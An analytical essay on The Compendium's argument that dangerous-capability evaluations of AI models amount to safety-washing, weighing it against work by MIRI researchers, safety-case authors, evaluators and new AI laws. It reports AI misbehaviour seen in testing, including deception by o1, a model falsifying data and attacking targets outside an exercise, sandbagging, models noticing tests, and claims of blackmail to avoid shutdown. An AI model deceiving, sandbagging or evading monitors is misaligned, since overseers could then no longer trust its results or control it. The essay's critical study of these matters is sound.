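# The Compendium's critique of AI evaluations as safety-washing

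## The Compendium and its argument against governing AI by testing

*The Compendium*, by Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and three colleagues, is a 2024 online document about the risk AI poses to human survival. It argues that AI companies are racing to build systems nobody will be able to control, and that existing work on AI safety and governance will not stop the race. Much of that work consists of testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Critics who share the authors' outlook think these tests cannot show that a model is safe, and that they mainly make it look responsible to keep building larger models. They call this safety-washing, which means presenting work as a safety measure when it mainly improves the reputation of those creating the risk. Many people who run the tests or write policy around them disagree.

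### From a test to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Testers give the model tasks and score what it produces. A poor score may only mean that they asked badly, so they put a lot of effort into elicitation, which means using prompting, software tools and extra training (fine-tuning) to bring out the most a model can do. The vast majority of current evaluations are what CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, calls behavioural, meaning that testers look at what a model does without examining how it does it internally. CeSIA hopes that testers will come to combine these evaluations with evidence from inside the model.

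AI companies test their own models. Outside evaluation organisations also test them, mainly METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

A frontier safety policy sets out how a company will act on its models' test results. It is a published commitment to add safeguards, or stop, when the models reach stated capability thresholds. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023 and a company piloted the first such policy that September. METR later listed twelve, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *The limits of black box evaluations* describes the approach as monitoring increasingly powerful models and acting on the results. The details vary, but the company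 names an ability it would consider dangerous, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models as they grow. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must add the safeguards it promised. If the model falls short, development continues on the basis of an inability argument: the model is safe because tests show that it cannot do the dangerous thing.

One reason for this arrangement, as CeSIA points out, is that without a structured policy, competition might push companies to scale up their models faster than their safety measures can cope with. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, concedes that nobody has a perfect answer to how safe a given model is, but still calls evaluations the best tool available. Since defenders of the practice already admit that it is imperfect, Leahy and his co-authors need to show that it does harm, or at least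 that it gets in the way of something better.

### The view at Conjecture before The Compendium

Leahy and Alfour founded Conjecture with Sid Black in late 2021. The for-profit London company works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and raised $10 million from venture capitalists. Andrea Miotti, another of the five authors, worked at Conjecture and directed ControlAI, a campaign group. The other two authors are Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi.

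Doubts about evaluations were circulating at Conjecture well before 2024. In the summer of 2023, an intern wrote up the company's strategy, trying to state it as its holders would, and later published the text after staff had commented on a draft. It is a reconstruction, and the intern did not agree with all of it, so it is not an official position. According to the text, evaluation organisations could do harm on balance even if evaluations add some safety, because they belong to the same community as the AI companies and share its assumption that someone will build very powerful AI and that only the precautions are open to question. The stronger these organisations grow, the more their work looks like sufficient protection, and the harder it becomes to propose anything else.

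The intern, pressed to give the best version of this position, added three arguments. First, AI companies choose which evaluators to work with and control both their access to the model and what they may publish. Second, methods for eliciting a model's capabilities are immature, so a new technique could reveal far more capability in an old model and make its earlier test results worthless. Third, evaluations draw attention away from limits on computing power, which Conjecture preferred because they would be harder for companies to game. The intern's own conclusion was milder than this position. It was that evaluations could become trustworthy if public authorities appointed the auditors and the law guaranteed those auditors access.

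In October 2023 the complaint became public and much angrier. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) accused people in AI safety of privately believing that AI development should stop while publicly endorsing RSPs. It argued that when respected safety researchers endorse a scaling policy more loudly than they voice their wish for a halt, politicians and journalists conclude that there is an acceptable way to continue. They prefer that option because it is easier than stopping, and anyone who still asks for a stop looks like an extremist. The essay's example is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began as a team. ARC had presented its version of the policy as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour singled out ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, and wrote that his RSPs "are being used to safety-wash scaling". ControlAI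 campaigned on the same theme that autumn, at first without naming its organisers. It rented a truck that circled Parliament Square in London, with a slogan against responsible scaling on the back and a video of Christiano putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%.

Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He wrote that catastrophic risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, but that this looked costly and politically difficult, and he expected it to require clearer evidence of risk. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the charge of lying on other grounds, arguing that many of the accused really do think measures short of a pause would work. He estimated that well-implemented RSPs, if a regulator required them, could bring the risk below 5%, partly by forcing a stop where one appeared necessary. These replies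 greatly weaken the accusation of bad faith, but they don't address the effect on politicians, since a sincere endorsement can make a halt look extreme just as well as an insincere one. Christiano's last point also captures the underlying disagreement better than the essay does, since he expected a slowdown to need clearer evidence of danger first, whereas Leahy and Alfour thought that development should already have stopped.

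In the summary of *The Compendium* a year later, Leahy and colleagues used a different word, writing that the companies have "co-opted" many safety and governance efforts. "Safety-washing" is a blunter name for the same charge when it concerns tests and scaling policies, and Alfour made it directly against the evaluation organisations in a 2026 essay. Ren and colleagues gave the word another meaning in 2024, applying it to safety benchmarks whose scores mostly track a model's general capability, so that ordinary technical progress passes for progress in safety. Their complaint is about measurement, and someone could accept it and still think well of dangerous-capability evaluations.

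### The argument

Leahy and colleagues do not mention evaluations in their summary, which they wrote for readers with no technical background. A reader has to assemble the case against governing AI by testing from what they write about intelligence, regulation and the AI race. In its strongest form, that case has five premises.

1. An evaluation records what a model did under the conditions the testers set. It does not explain why the model did it, and so gives little ground for saying what the model would do under other conditions.
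2. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that would tell us in advance what a system will be able to do.
3. Frontier safety policies belong to a reactive framework, in which development continues until somebody has shown a danger. This reverses the usual burden of proof for high-risk technologies.
4. When a model does reach a dangerous threshold, people dispute that it has.
5. The companies in the race have co-opted much of the work on safety and governance, and use it to keep going.

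The Compendium concludes that humanity must oppose the race itself and build global governance that can control the technology. Its premises about behaviour, the reactive framework and disputed thresholds concern evaluations and the policies built on them. Its points about the missing theory and co-option would also count against almost any other safety work that companies do or pay for.

**Behaviour without explanation.** The Compendium comes closest to this premise when it discusses how companies correct their models. It says that fine-tuning and similar methods teach a system not to display a problem but leave the problem in place. If so, a test that looks only at what the model displays will not show whether the problem remains. One reader replied that good behaviour does carry over to new situations in practice. Another cited three new papers, including one of their own, in which chat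 models that refused to explain how to do something harmful would do it once they had the tools to act as agents. The first reader then pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, still refused in 85% of cases. So good behaviour carried over only partly, and the extent varied by model. This makes it hard to certify a model from its behaviour in one setting, though that behaviour is still some evidence of how it will act in others.

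ControlAI's *The Race to AGI* shares The Compendium's premise that there is no theory of intelligence. Developers grow modern AI systems by feeding them data, do not need to understand them to build them, and consistently fail to predict when new skills will appear. An evaluator who reports that a model cannot do something has therefore only failed to observe the ability, and has no theory with which to show that it is absent.

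The Compendium also uses this ignorance to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do everything a person can do on a computer. Leahy and colleagues argue that since no theory sets a limit to AI, we must go by the observation that capabilities are rising fast and passing human benchmarks, and expect the trend to continue to AGI. Benchmarks are also behavioural tests, so the Compendium trusts such tests to show what AI can do but not what it can't. This asymmetry is defensible, because one success proves an ability and no number of failures quite disproves it. Still, the forecast extrapolates from test results, so anyone who accepts it must also accept that behavioural tests are quite informative.

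The Compendium argues that the companies' framework is reactive, whereas in most areas of law society requires safeguards before harm occurs. It also argues that the companies' proposals include no roadmap for government enforcement and let each company amend its own rules. A reader objected that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) are proactive, because Anthropic defines a level of danger and the tests for it before any model reaches that level, and the safeguards must be ready when one does.

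The objection is right that a capability threshold is supposed to come well before any harm, and The Compendium blurs the two when it describes the companies as if they were waiting for accidents. But its argument about the burden of proof still holds. Under a scaling policy, the company may continue unless a test comes out positive, so a missing or weak test favours continuing, whereas under the rule The Compendium calls for, it would favour stopping.

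Moving the burden would not eliminate testing. Drug makers must produce evidence before they sell a medicine, and much of it comes from trials that record what happens to patients, sometimes even when nobody fully understands how the drug works. Regulators accept this behavioural evidence because they have long experience of which trials predict later outcomes. Whether they could come to trust AI evaluations in the same way is a separate question from who should have to run them.

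Leahy and colleagues expect that when a model crosses an alarming threshold, people will dispute it instead of agreeing to act. Optimists about the reactive framework hope that such a crossing will come before a real disaster and bring the world to agreement. Leahy and colleagues cite the AI Effect, the long-standing habit of deciding, once a machine can do something, that it never required real intelligence. Their recent example was o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. Testers had reported that it behaved deceptively, and others had questioned the reports.

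This passage drew the most pointed factual correction. A reader objected that critics of those reports had a good reason, because the tests measured whether o1 was capable of deception and the testers had induced the behaviour, so the results did not show a model deceiving people of its own accord. The authors replied that a handful of people had told them the same. They promised to reread the literature and said they would probably change the wording, either to clarify their criticism or to correct it.

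The Compendium's example is weaker than its premise requires. A supporting case would be one in which everyone accepted a threshold beforehand and some of them rejected it once a model reached it. With o1, people were arguing about what an experiment had measured, as researchers should when a result is surprising. Another reader said that the appeal to the AI Effect would have been convincing before ChatGPT, but that the US government had since begun to take AI capabilities almost seriously enough.

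Joe Collman had made a better argument for the premise a year earlier, in a comment on the essay by Leahy and Alfour. He doubted that an RSP would ever trigger a pause without objective tests that everyone had agreed to. A company could always concede that the danger was somewhat high but say that pausing alone would not help. It could then accept the result and continue without changing the standard it had set.

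ControlAI accuses AI companies of capturing regulation under the guise of self-regulation. *The Compendium* extends the charge to technical research. It argues that interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, can help companies race faster. It also argues that scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, amounts to patching faults one at a time while helping Anthropic sell chatbots. A reader sympathetic to much of the document found this badly argued, and noted that scalable oversight includes too many different strategies to dismiss all at once. The same reader pointed out that *The Compendium* quotes Anthropic selectively. It contrasts the release of Claude with the company's statement that it avoids publishing work that would speed up AI progress. The reader argued that, in context, Anthropic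 was talking about publishing its methods, and that it went on to explain that it had held back the first Claude in 2022 and released a version once the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed.

Even if the charge of co-option is true, it does not show that a given test result is wrong, because a company can use an accurate evaluation for publicity. Co-option would explain why evaluators might publish less than they know, or why politicians might mistake a narrow finding for a general assurance, but these claims about conduct need evidence in each case.

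One reader complained more generally that the chapter on AI safety was too short and too metaphorical to persuade anyone who did not already agree. The reader cited its comparison of humans checking the research of advanced AI to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. The reader expected something less extreme, in which smart scientists review somewhat smarter ones, require them to show their work in progress, and test them in a very large range of extreme situations. The difference matters for evaluations because testers can learn from each generation of AI before they face the next if systems improve gradually, but not if there is a sudden jump. In reply to a related complaint about their argument about extinction, the authors said that several people had found it too thin, technical readers much more often than others, and that they were working to improve it.

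### What would replace governing by tests

Based on this conclusion, ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* calls on governments, as a first step, to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, meaning systems vastly smarter than any person and more capable than any country, and to restrict the key capabilities that would make it possible. As evidence of the danger, it says that AI systems already lie, blackmail and even attempt to kill in testing scenarios to avoid shutdown. ControlAI can rely on these evaluations without contradicting itself, because a test that exposes dangerous behaviour does not depend on the inability argument.

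The demand would still require testing, because somebody would have to find out whether a system had a prohibited capability, and they would have the same trouble eliciting capabilities that evaluators have now. Conjecture's older preference for limits on computing power avoids much of this trouble, since an inspector can count chips without knowing what the finished model can do. But such limits are cruder, and would stop some harmless systems and might miss a dangerous one that needs little computing power.

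The authors did not all agree about working inside government. After publication, a reader asked what they thought of people joining bodies such as the UK and US AI safety institutes. One author, who expected the others to differ, answered that joining government was "good and necessary", with two caveats.

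## Whether a test can show that an AI system is safe

If a model breaks into a computer during a test, the testers know that it can. If the model fails to break in, they know much less, since a better attempt might have succeeded. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that an evaluation sets a lower bound on what a model can do but cannot set an upper one. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing AI safety group.

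Their best example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the security flaws of one common type. After a Google team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better software to work with, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

### What 300 failures show

Suppose that testers set a model a dangerous task 300 times and it never succeeds. Let p be its chance of success on each attempt, and assume that the attempts are independent. The chance of 300 failures in a row is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p were 1%, this would come to about 5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. (A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of attempts.)

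At a rate of 1%, about 100 in 10,000 attempts would still succeed, and an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to bring the limit down to one in 10,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with its Astra model, includes a test by Apollo Research in which Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. A test of 300 runs would have missed behaviour this rare about 60% of the time. Readers need the number of attempts to make this calculation, but two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card omits the number of test items for one of its benchmarks.

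The 1% limit holds only for the tasks and the elicitation that the testers used. In another test in Astra's card, AISI gave the model hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulation and watched for attacks on targets outside the exercise. Astra made such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. More runs of either version would have revealed little about the other. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about exam-style tests. A model that gets 60% of one set of questions right will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but attackers do not choose their tasks from it.

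### How a reassuring result can mislead

**Weak elicitation.** Testers have no principled way of knowing when they have got the most out of a model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the AI Security Institute lists its methods, including prompting, fine-tuning and breaking a model's safeguards, and admits that it has "a long way to go" before it can claim to reach the ceiling of what a motivated attacker could achieve. Time is also short. The institute planned to start with automated tests that take a few days, and to do weeks of expert work only if the results were worrying. It recognised that a quick test might miss an ability, in which case nobody would do the slower work that could have found it.

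A correct test result may be wrong a year later because somebody has found a better way to use the model. The AI Security Institute therefore suggests testing again whenever a company adds a feature such as web search, or outsiders release new software for running AI agents. Retesting helps only if the company can still withdraw the model. Once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can keep a copy and improve it.

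Testers look for dangers they can imagine, so they may miss others. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that people miss. OpenAI has begun to test for something close to this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that one OpenAI evaluation tests whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology, on the grounds that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research "that are hard to anticipate". A high score would be a reason to expect unforeseen dangers, but it would not identify them.

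According to OpenAI, Astra showed more signs than earlier models of recognising when it was being tested. Partly for this reason, and partly because Apollo Research had so little time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

Apollo was testing how Astra chose to behave. A test of what a model can do goes wrong in this way only if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can try to prevent sandbagging by training the model on examples of the task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for known types of security flaw, but no one can supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

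### How much is common ground

Barnett and Thiergart still think evaluations can, in principle, show whether people could misuse an existing model, provided that the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose these advantages if someone steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators could outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state, and they don't think current evaluations meet the standard.

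The Compendium is much more pessimistic about forecasting. Companies look for precursor abilities, milder skills that should appear before the dangerous ones and give time to prepare. But the dangerous skill might appear before the next scheduled test, or a single advance might produce both at once.

Barnett and Thiergart are also pessimistic about systems that act on their own with goals nobody intended. Such a system might use abilities that its testers failed to bring out. It could also do harm while its developer was still training it or using it internally, before any final test. Testers can set traps to catch bad behaviour, but a system that avoids every trap may be well behaved or may have noticed the traps.

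This supports the premise in *The Compendium* that behaviour in a test is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. The support is strongest for the loss of human control, the danger that most concerns Leahy and colleagues, and weaker for misuse, where Barnett and Thiergart think that better evaluations could work. The two MIRI researchers do not call evaluations safety-washing. They warn against a false sense of security, but they want the tests to continue, with outside auditors getting the same access as the developers. They admit that they have no adequate answer to what would make AI safe instead.

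The evaluators had already conceded the main point, that their tests do not establish that a system is safe. In February 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, wrote of its evaluations that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". It said that it was a secondary check and not a regulator, and that it was not responsible for companies' decisions to release their models. Later that year it judged the science "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function". Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) likewise observe in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, that evaluations cannot give total confidence in a model's safety, "nor do researchers claim they can".

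*The Compendium* would misrepresent AISI if it accused it of certifying models. Its criticism is stronger against frontier safety policies, which allow a company to continue because a test found nothing, even though the people who ran the test would not call the model safe. An imperfect test may still be better than none, but whether it is good enough depends on how far the model is from being dangerous.

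### Wide margins

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give the fullest defence of drawing conclusions from failed attempts. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Six British industries already rely on safety cases. Clymer and colleagues compare the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (the inability argument), because he is in jail, because he doesn't steal, or because a trustworthy head of security says so.

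To make that argument, testers list the ways in which a system, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe. They then design proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that the system could do if it were able to cause the catastrophe, and train the system on demonstrations of them. If it still fails, the developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, but only by also claiming that the training would have brought out the ability if it was there, that the system will not acquire it while in use, and that the testers were about as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies.

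Clymer and colleagues admit that every one of those claims is open to doubt, so they propose a margin of safety. Besides checking whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, the developer checks whether it can do much easier versions of the task, or even the component skills. A model that fails at those would have to improve enormously to become dangerous, and testers can rule out an enormous improvement with more confidence than a small one. For example, they don't need a perfect upper bound on the abilities of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to conclude that it will not cause a catastrophe.

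The Naptime result is weaker evidence against this argument than it seems, because GPT-4 Turbo did not have a wide margin to begin with. It was already exploiting one flaw in twenty before it got better tools. The result does show how much an ability can improve without retraining, and therefore how wide the margin needs to be.

Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments "strong" for the confidence they can give, meaning that such an argument could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level on its own. They rate them "weak" for scalability. A system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a major economy, by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. The argument therefore works for models that are far from dangerous but stops working as models become more useful. This makes *The Compendium*'s case strong for the systems it fears but weak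 for a model like GPT-2.

Barnett and Thiergart propose to use margins in the other direction. Because a test result is only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, they would set red lines well short of the point at which a model becomes dangerous, and require developers to stop there until they could make a more principled case for safety. They expect pressure at that point to find a quick, incomplete fix, or to argue that the science is too young for a positive result to justify a halt. The margin offers no protection if developers can wait until a bad result to object that the tests are immature.

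### Tests combined with safeguards

Once a model can do something dangerous, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. The developer has to make what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, which says that the system could cause a catastrophe if left alone but that monitoring and other restrictions prevent it. A safety case can combine the two kinds of argument, relying on inability for one danger and on safeguards for another.

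*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains why this requires testing the model both without and with its safeguards. The combined results affect what a company can reasonably do.

| | With safeguards, the model refuses dangerous requests | With safeguards, it still complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Without safeguards, tests find no dangerous ability** | Probably low risk, even if the company publishes the weights | Perhaps safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model |
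| **Without safeguards, tests find a dangerous ability** | Perhaps safe on the company's own servers, but not with published weights | Unsafe to release without stronger safeguards |

A recent case shows what the second set of tests can add. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, examined Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with different layers of protection switched on and off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one early version with the outer filters disabled rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The flaw was in a backup layer, since the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. Still, the test led to a repair before release, which counts against the idea that evaluations only reassure.

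Still, the same asymmetry applies to safeguards, since one successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but a hundred unsuccessful ones do not rule out that a cleverer attacker would succeed. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat tests of a protected model as another lower bound, this time on the harm that an attacker could do. The developer does have one new advantage, because it can watch for attacks and strengthen a safeguard after release, as long as it keeps control of the weights.

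Companies soon moved from arguing that their models were unable to do harm to arguing that safeguards would prevent it. In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops tests of such safeguards, predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan of METR expected companies to argue instead that a model could do no harm if people watched it closely enough. He thought the field was "not at all" ready for this because tests of countermeasures were still rudimentary.

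By late 2026 the prediction had largely come true. OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High risk in both cybersecurity and biology, and relied on safeguards to release them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers a single model that the company released in two versions because of its abilities. Anthropic explained that the version for general use had extra safeguards to block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

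In September, Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. This means that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore can't argue that Astra is safe because it is unable to do serious harm.

OpenAI can still make some narrower arguments, such as that GPT-6.2 Astra falls short of the worst biological abilities. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the model is Critical for cybersecurity but only High for biology and AI self-improvement, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for the High and Critical levels in biology. But the model has already crossed the High threshold in biology, so OpenAI's argument has much less of the margin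 that Clymer and colleagues considered essential.

### When tests overstate the danger

Tests can also overestimate what a model can do. The AI Security Institute warns that this will happen if testers develop their prompts on the same tasks that they later use to score the model. A more basic problem is that a model can pass a proxy task without being able to do the dangerous thing that the task stands for, or help anyone else do it. Scholefield and colleagues report that Luca Righetti, a researcher who has argued for harder tests, thinks a model that fails a dangerous-capability evaluation is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggested a randomised trial with non-experts as a more convincing test.

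He later helped to lead one on related laboratory skills. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters off. The others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

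Computer-based tests gave a very different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks, which often use questions written by experts, miss the difficulties of a beginner who can't recognise a wrong answer or doesn't know what to ask next. Benchmarks also leave out manual skills. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

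The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55% of those without it), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

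Hong and colleagues had also expected far more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that models with high benchmark scores did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in the summer of 2025. It is much weaker evidence about experts or about later models with better tools, and the researchers caution against using it to estimate the worst case.

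## Whether evaluators prepare the way for regulation or take its place

A test may be worth running even if it cannot prove a model safe, provided somebody has the power to act on the result. Alfour's 2026 essay against the evaluation organisations is largely about who has that power. He argues that METR, Apollo Research and AISI rely on laws that do not exist and draw effort away from passing such laws, that they leave the public to prove AI dangerous, and that they are not independent of the companies whose models they test. He opposes further investment in their work and thinks that ending it may be right.

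Alfour advises ControlAI and recommends it to funders as an alternative, so he has an interest in where the money goes. None of the commenters who replied to his essay wrote as staff of METR, Apollo or AISI. Those organisations had discussed many of the same problems elsewhere, sometimes more harshly than their defenders did.

### The laws evaluators were counting on

Alfour takes his first argument from Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), which describes how outside auditors could reduce catastrophic risk. They might catch a dangerous system before its developer releases it or connects it to the internet. They would let developers find out whether a safety method had worked while a failure was still survivable. Their demonstrations might also persuade politicians to require safety measures or slow AI down. Apollo listed its assumptions, including that regulations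 would require independent audits and action when an audit found something worrying. It wrote that "there is not much point in doing audits" if auditors' recommendations change nothing.

Alfour replies that no such regulation exists, and that people worried about extinction should have been campaigning for it instead. But Apollo acknowledged in the same document that auditors could only make non-binding recommendations. It assumed that regulation would come, and hoped its own work would help bring it about. The plan therefore fails only if the laws are never passed, or if testing makes them less likely.

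Several commenters thought that testing made regulation more likely. One called regulation a chicken-and-egg problem, because legislators struggle to pass a rule when nobody knows how to implement it. They could create an agency with broad powers and let it work out the details, but that takes more political will. Another argued that once competent evaluators exist, a law only has to require companies to use them. The longest reply listed laws already passed in the EU, California, New York, Texas and South Korea. Its author believed that evaluators had often helped to pass such laws, but gave no example.

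In a guide to the main laws on frontier AI, METR (2026) gives enough detail to compare them with Apollo's two conditions.

| | Must outsiders test the model? | Must the company act on a bad result? |
|---|---|---|
| **EU Code of Practice** | Yes, for companies that sign, with two exceptions | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable by criteria the company sets |
| **California, SB 53** | No, but the company must disclose how far outsiders were involved | Only as its own published framework promises |
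| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | No, as in California | As in California |
| **Illinois, SB 315** (audits from January 2028) | No, but outsiders must audit the company's compliance | As in California |

The EU's AI Act itself requires developers to evaluate their models and assess the risks, as *Simple summary of AI safety laws* explains. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to comply. CSET describes the code as voluntary, but a company that declines to sign, such as Meta, must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed.

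Signatories should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months afterwards for their most capable ones. The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can avoid outside evaluation only if its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is the best evidence against Alfour here, because companies could use it to escape the requirement if organisations like Apollo and METR did not exist.

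When a company finds a risk unacceptable, it must take immediate corrective action, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The company decides what counts as unacceptable, but it has to explain its criteria to the EU's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

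New York came closer to what Apollo had in mind but then weakened its bill. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general block a model, and earlier drafts required third-party audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act has no such audits. The governor signed the last amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final act is close to California's law, with more detailed frameworks and faster incident reporting. Evaluation organisations already existed when New York dropped the audits, so their existence does not guarantee that lawmakers will use them.

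Illinois will require a yearly independent audit of whether the company wrote and followed its framework and published its reports. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the models are safe.

By 2026, Alfour's claim that no such regulation existed was wrong about Europe and close to right about the United States. The state laws have made frontier safety policies legally binding. Evaluators can count this as a success, since METR introduced the idea of such policies, but Alfour can answer that the states have let each company write the rules it must obey.

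His claim that testing draws effort away from regulation holds only if the laws would have been stronger without evaluators. He offers little evidence for this beyond how prominent evaluations have become among people worried about extinction. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that most policymakers have never heard of the extinction risk, and that policy organisations are too concerned with respectability to tell them. Testing would contribute to this ignorance if it occupied people who would otherwise speak out, or if it reassured officials. A sympathetic commenter explained that honestly telling an official that a model cannot yet cause a particular catastrophe may leave the official complacent about AI, and perhaps later wishing that somebody had been more insistent.

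The AI companies have moved towards the evaluators' position. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that by July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the day it began work, which would meet both of Apollo's conditions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body that would start with voluntary reviews. None of them wanted a broad crackdown. Outside testing may have made regulation easier for the companies to accept, but they may also accept it because it lets them continue developing AI.

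### Who has to prove what

Many experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely this is, when it might happen and how to prevent it. Alfour argues that in a field this immature, a company should bear the burden of proving beyond a shadow of doubt that its research will not kill everyone. He thinks evaluators have accepted the reactive framework instead. He quotes AISI's refusal to call any system safe as an admission that the tests cannot provide this proof.

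The commenter who wrote the longest reply sympathized with this but thought it misplaced the blame. In common-law countries people may generally do what no law forbids, so anyone who wants to regulate AI already has to persuade legislators, and evaluators did not create that burden. This is a fair point about how a law gets passed, but Alfour is also talking about what the law should require afterwards, and evaluators do have a choice about that.

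The evaluators' choices are more mixed than he allows. Apollo's auditing plan fits his description, since it calls for the power to stop a deployment when auditors find evidence of dangerous capabilities. But Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* also stresses the importance of safety cases before a company uses a system internally. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that the system is safe. Similarly, the EU's code requires signatories to justify to the AI Office, at the point of release, why the remaining risks are acceptable.

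Alfour's other complaint is that evaluators mostly test models shortly before release, while many forecasters expect the danger to arise during development. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, made a similar point in a 2025 interview. She wanted companies to examine their best existing models before starting a large training run, work out how close those models were to a dangerous threshold, and check that the safeguards would be ready in time. Once a company has spent heavily on a model, it is hard not to use it, at least internally. She also suggested that testing before release could do harm if it delayed outsiders' first look at what the company had built. California's law addresses a small part of this problem by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months.

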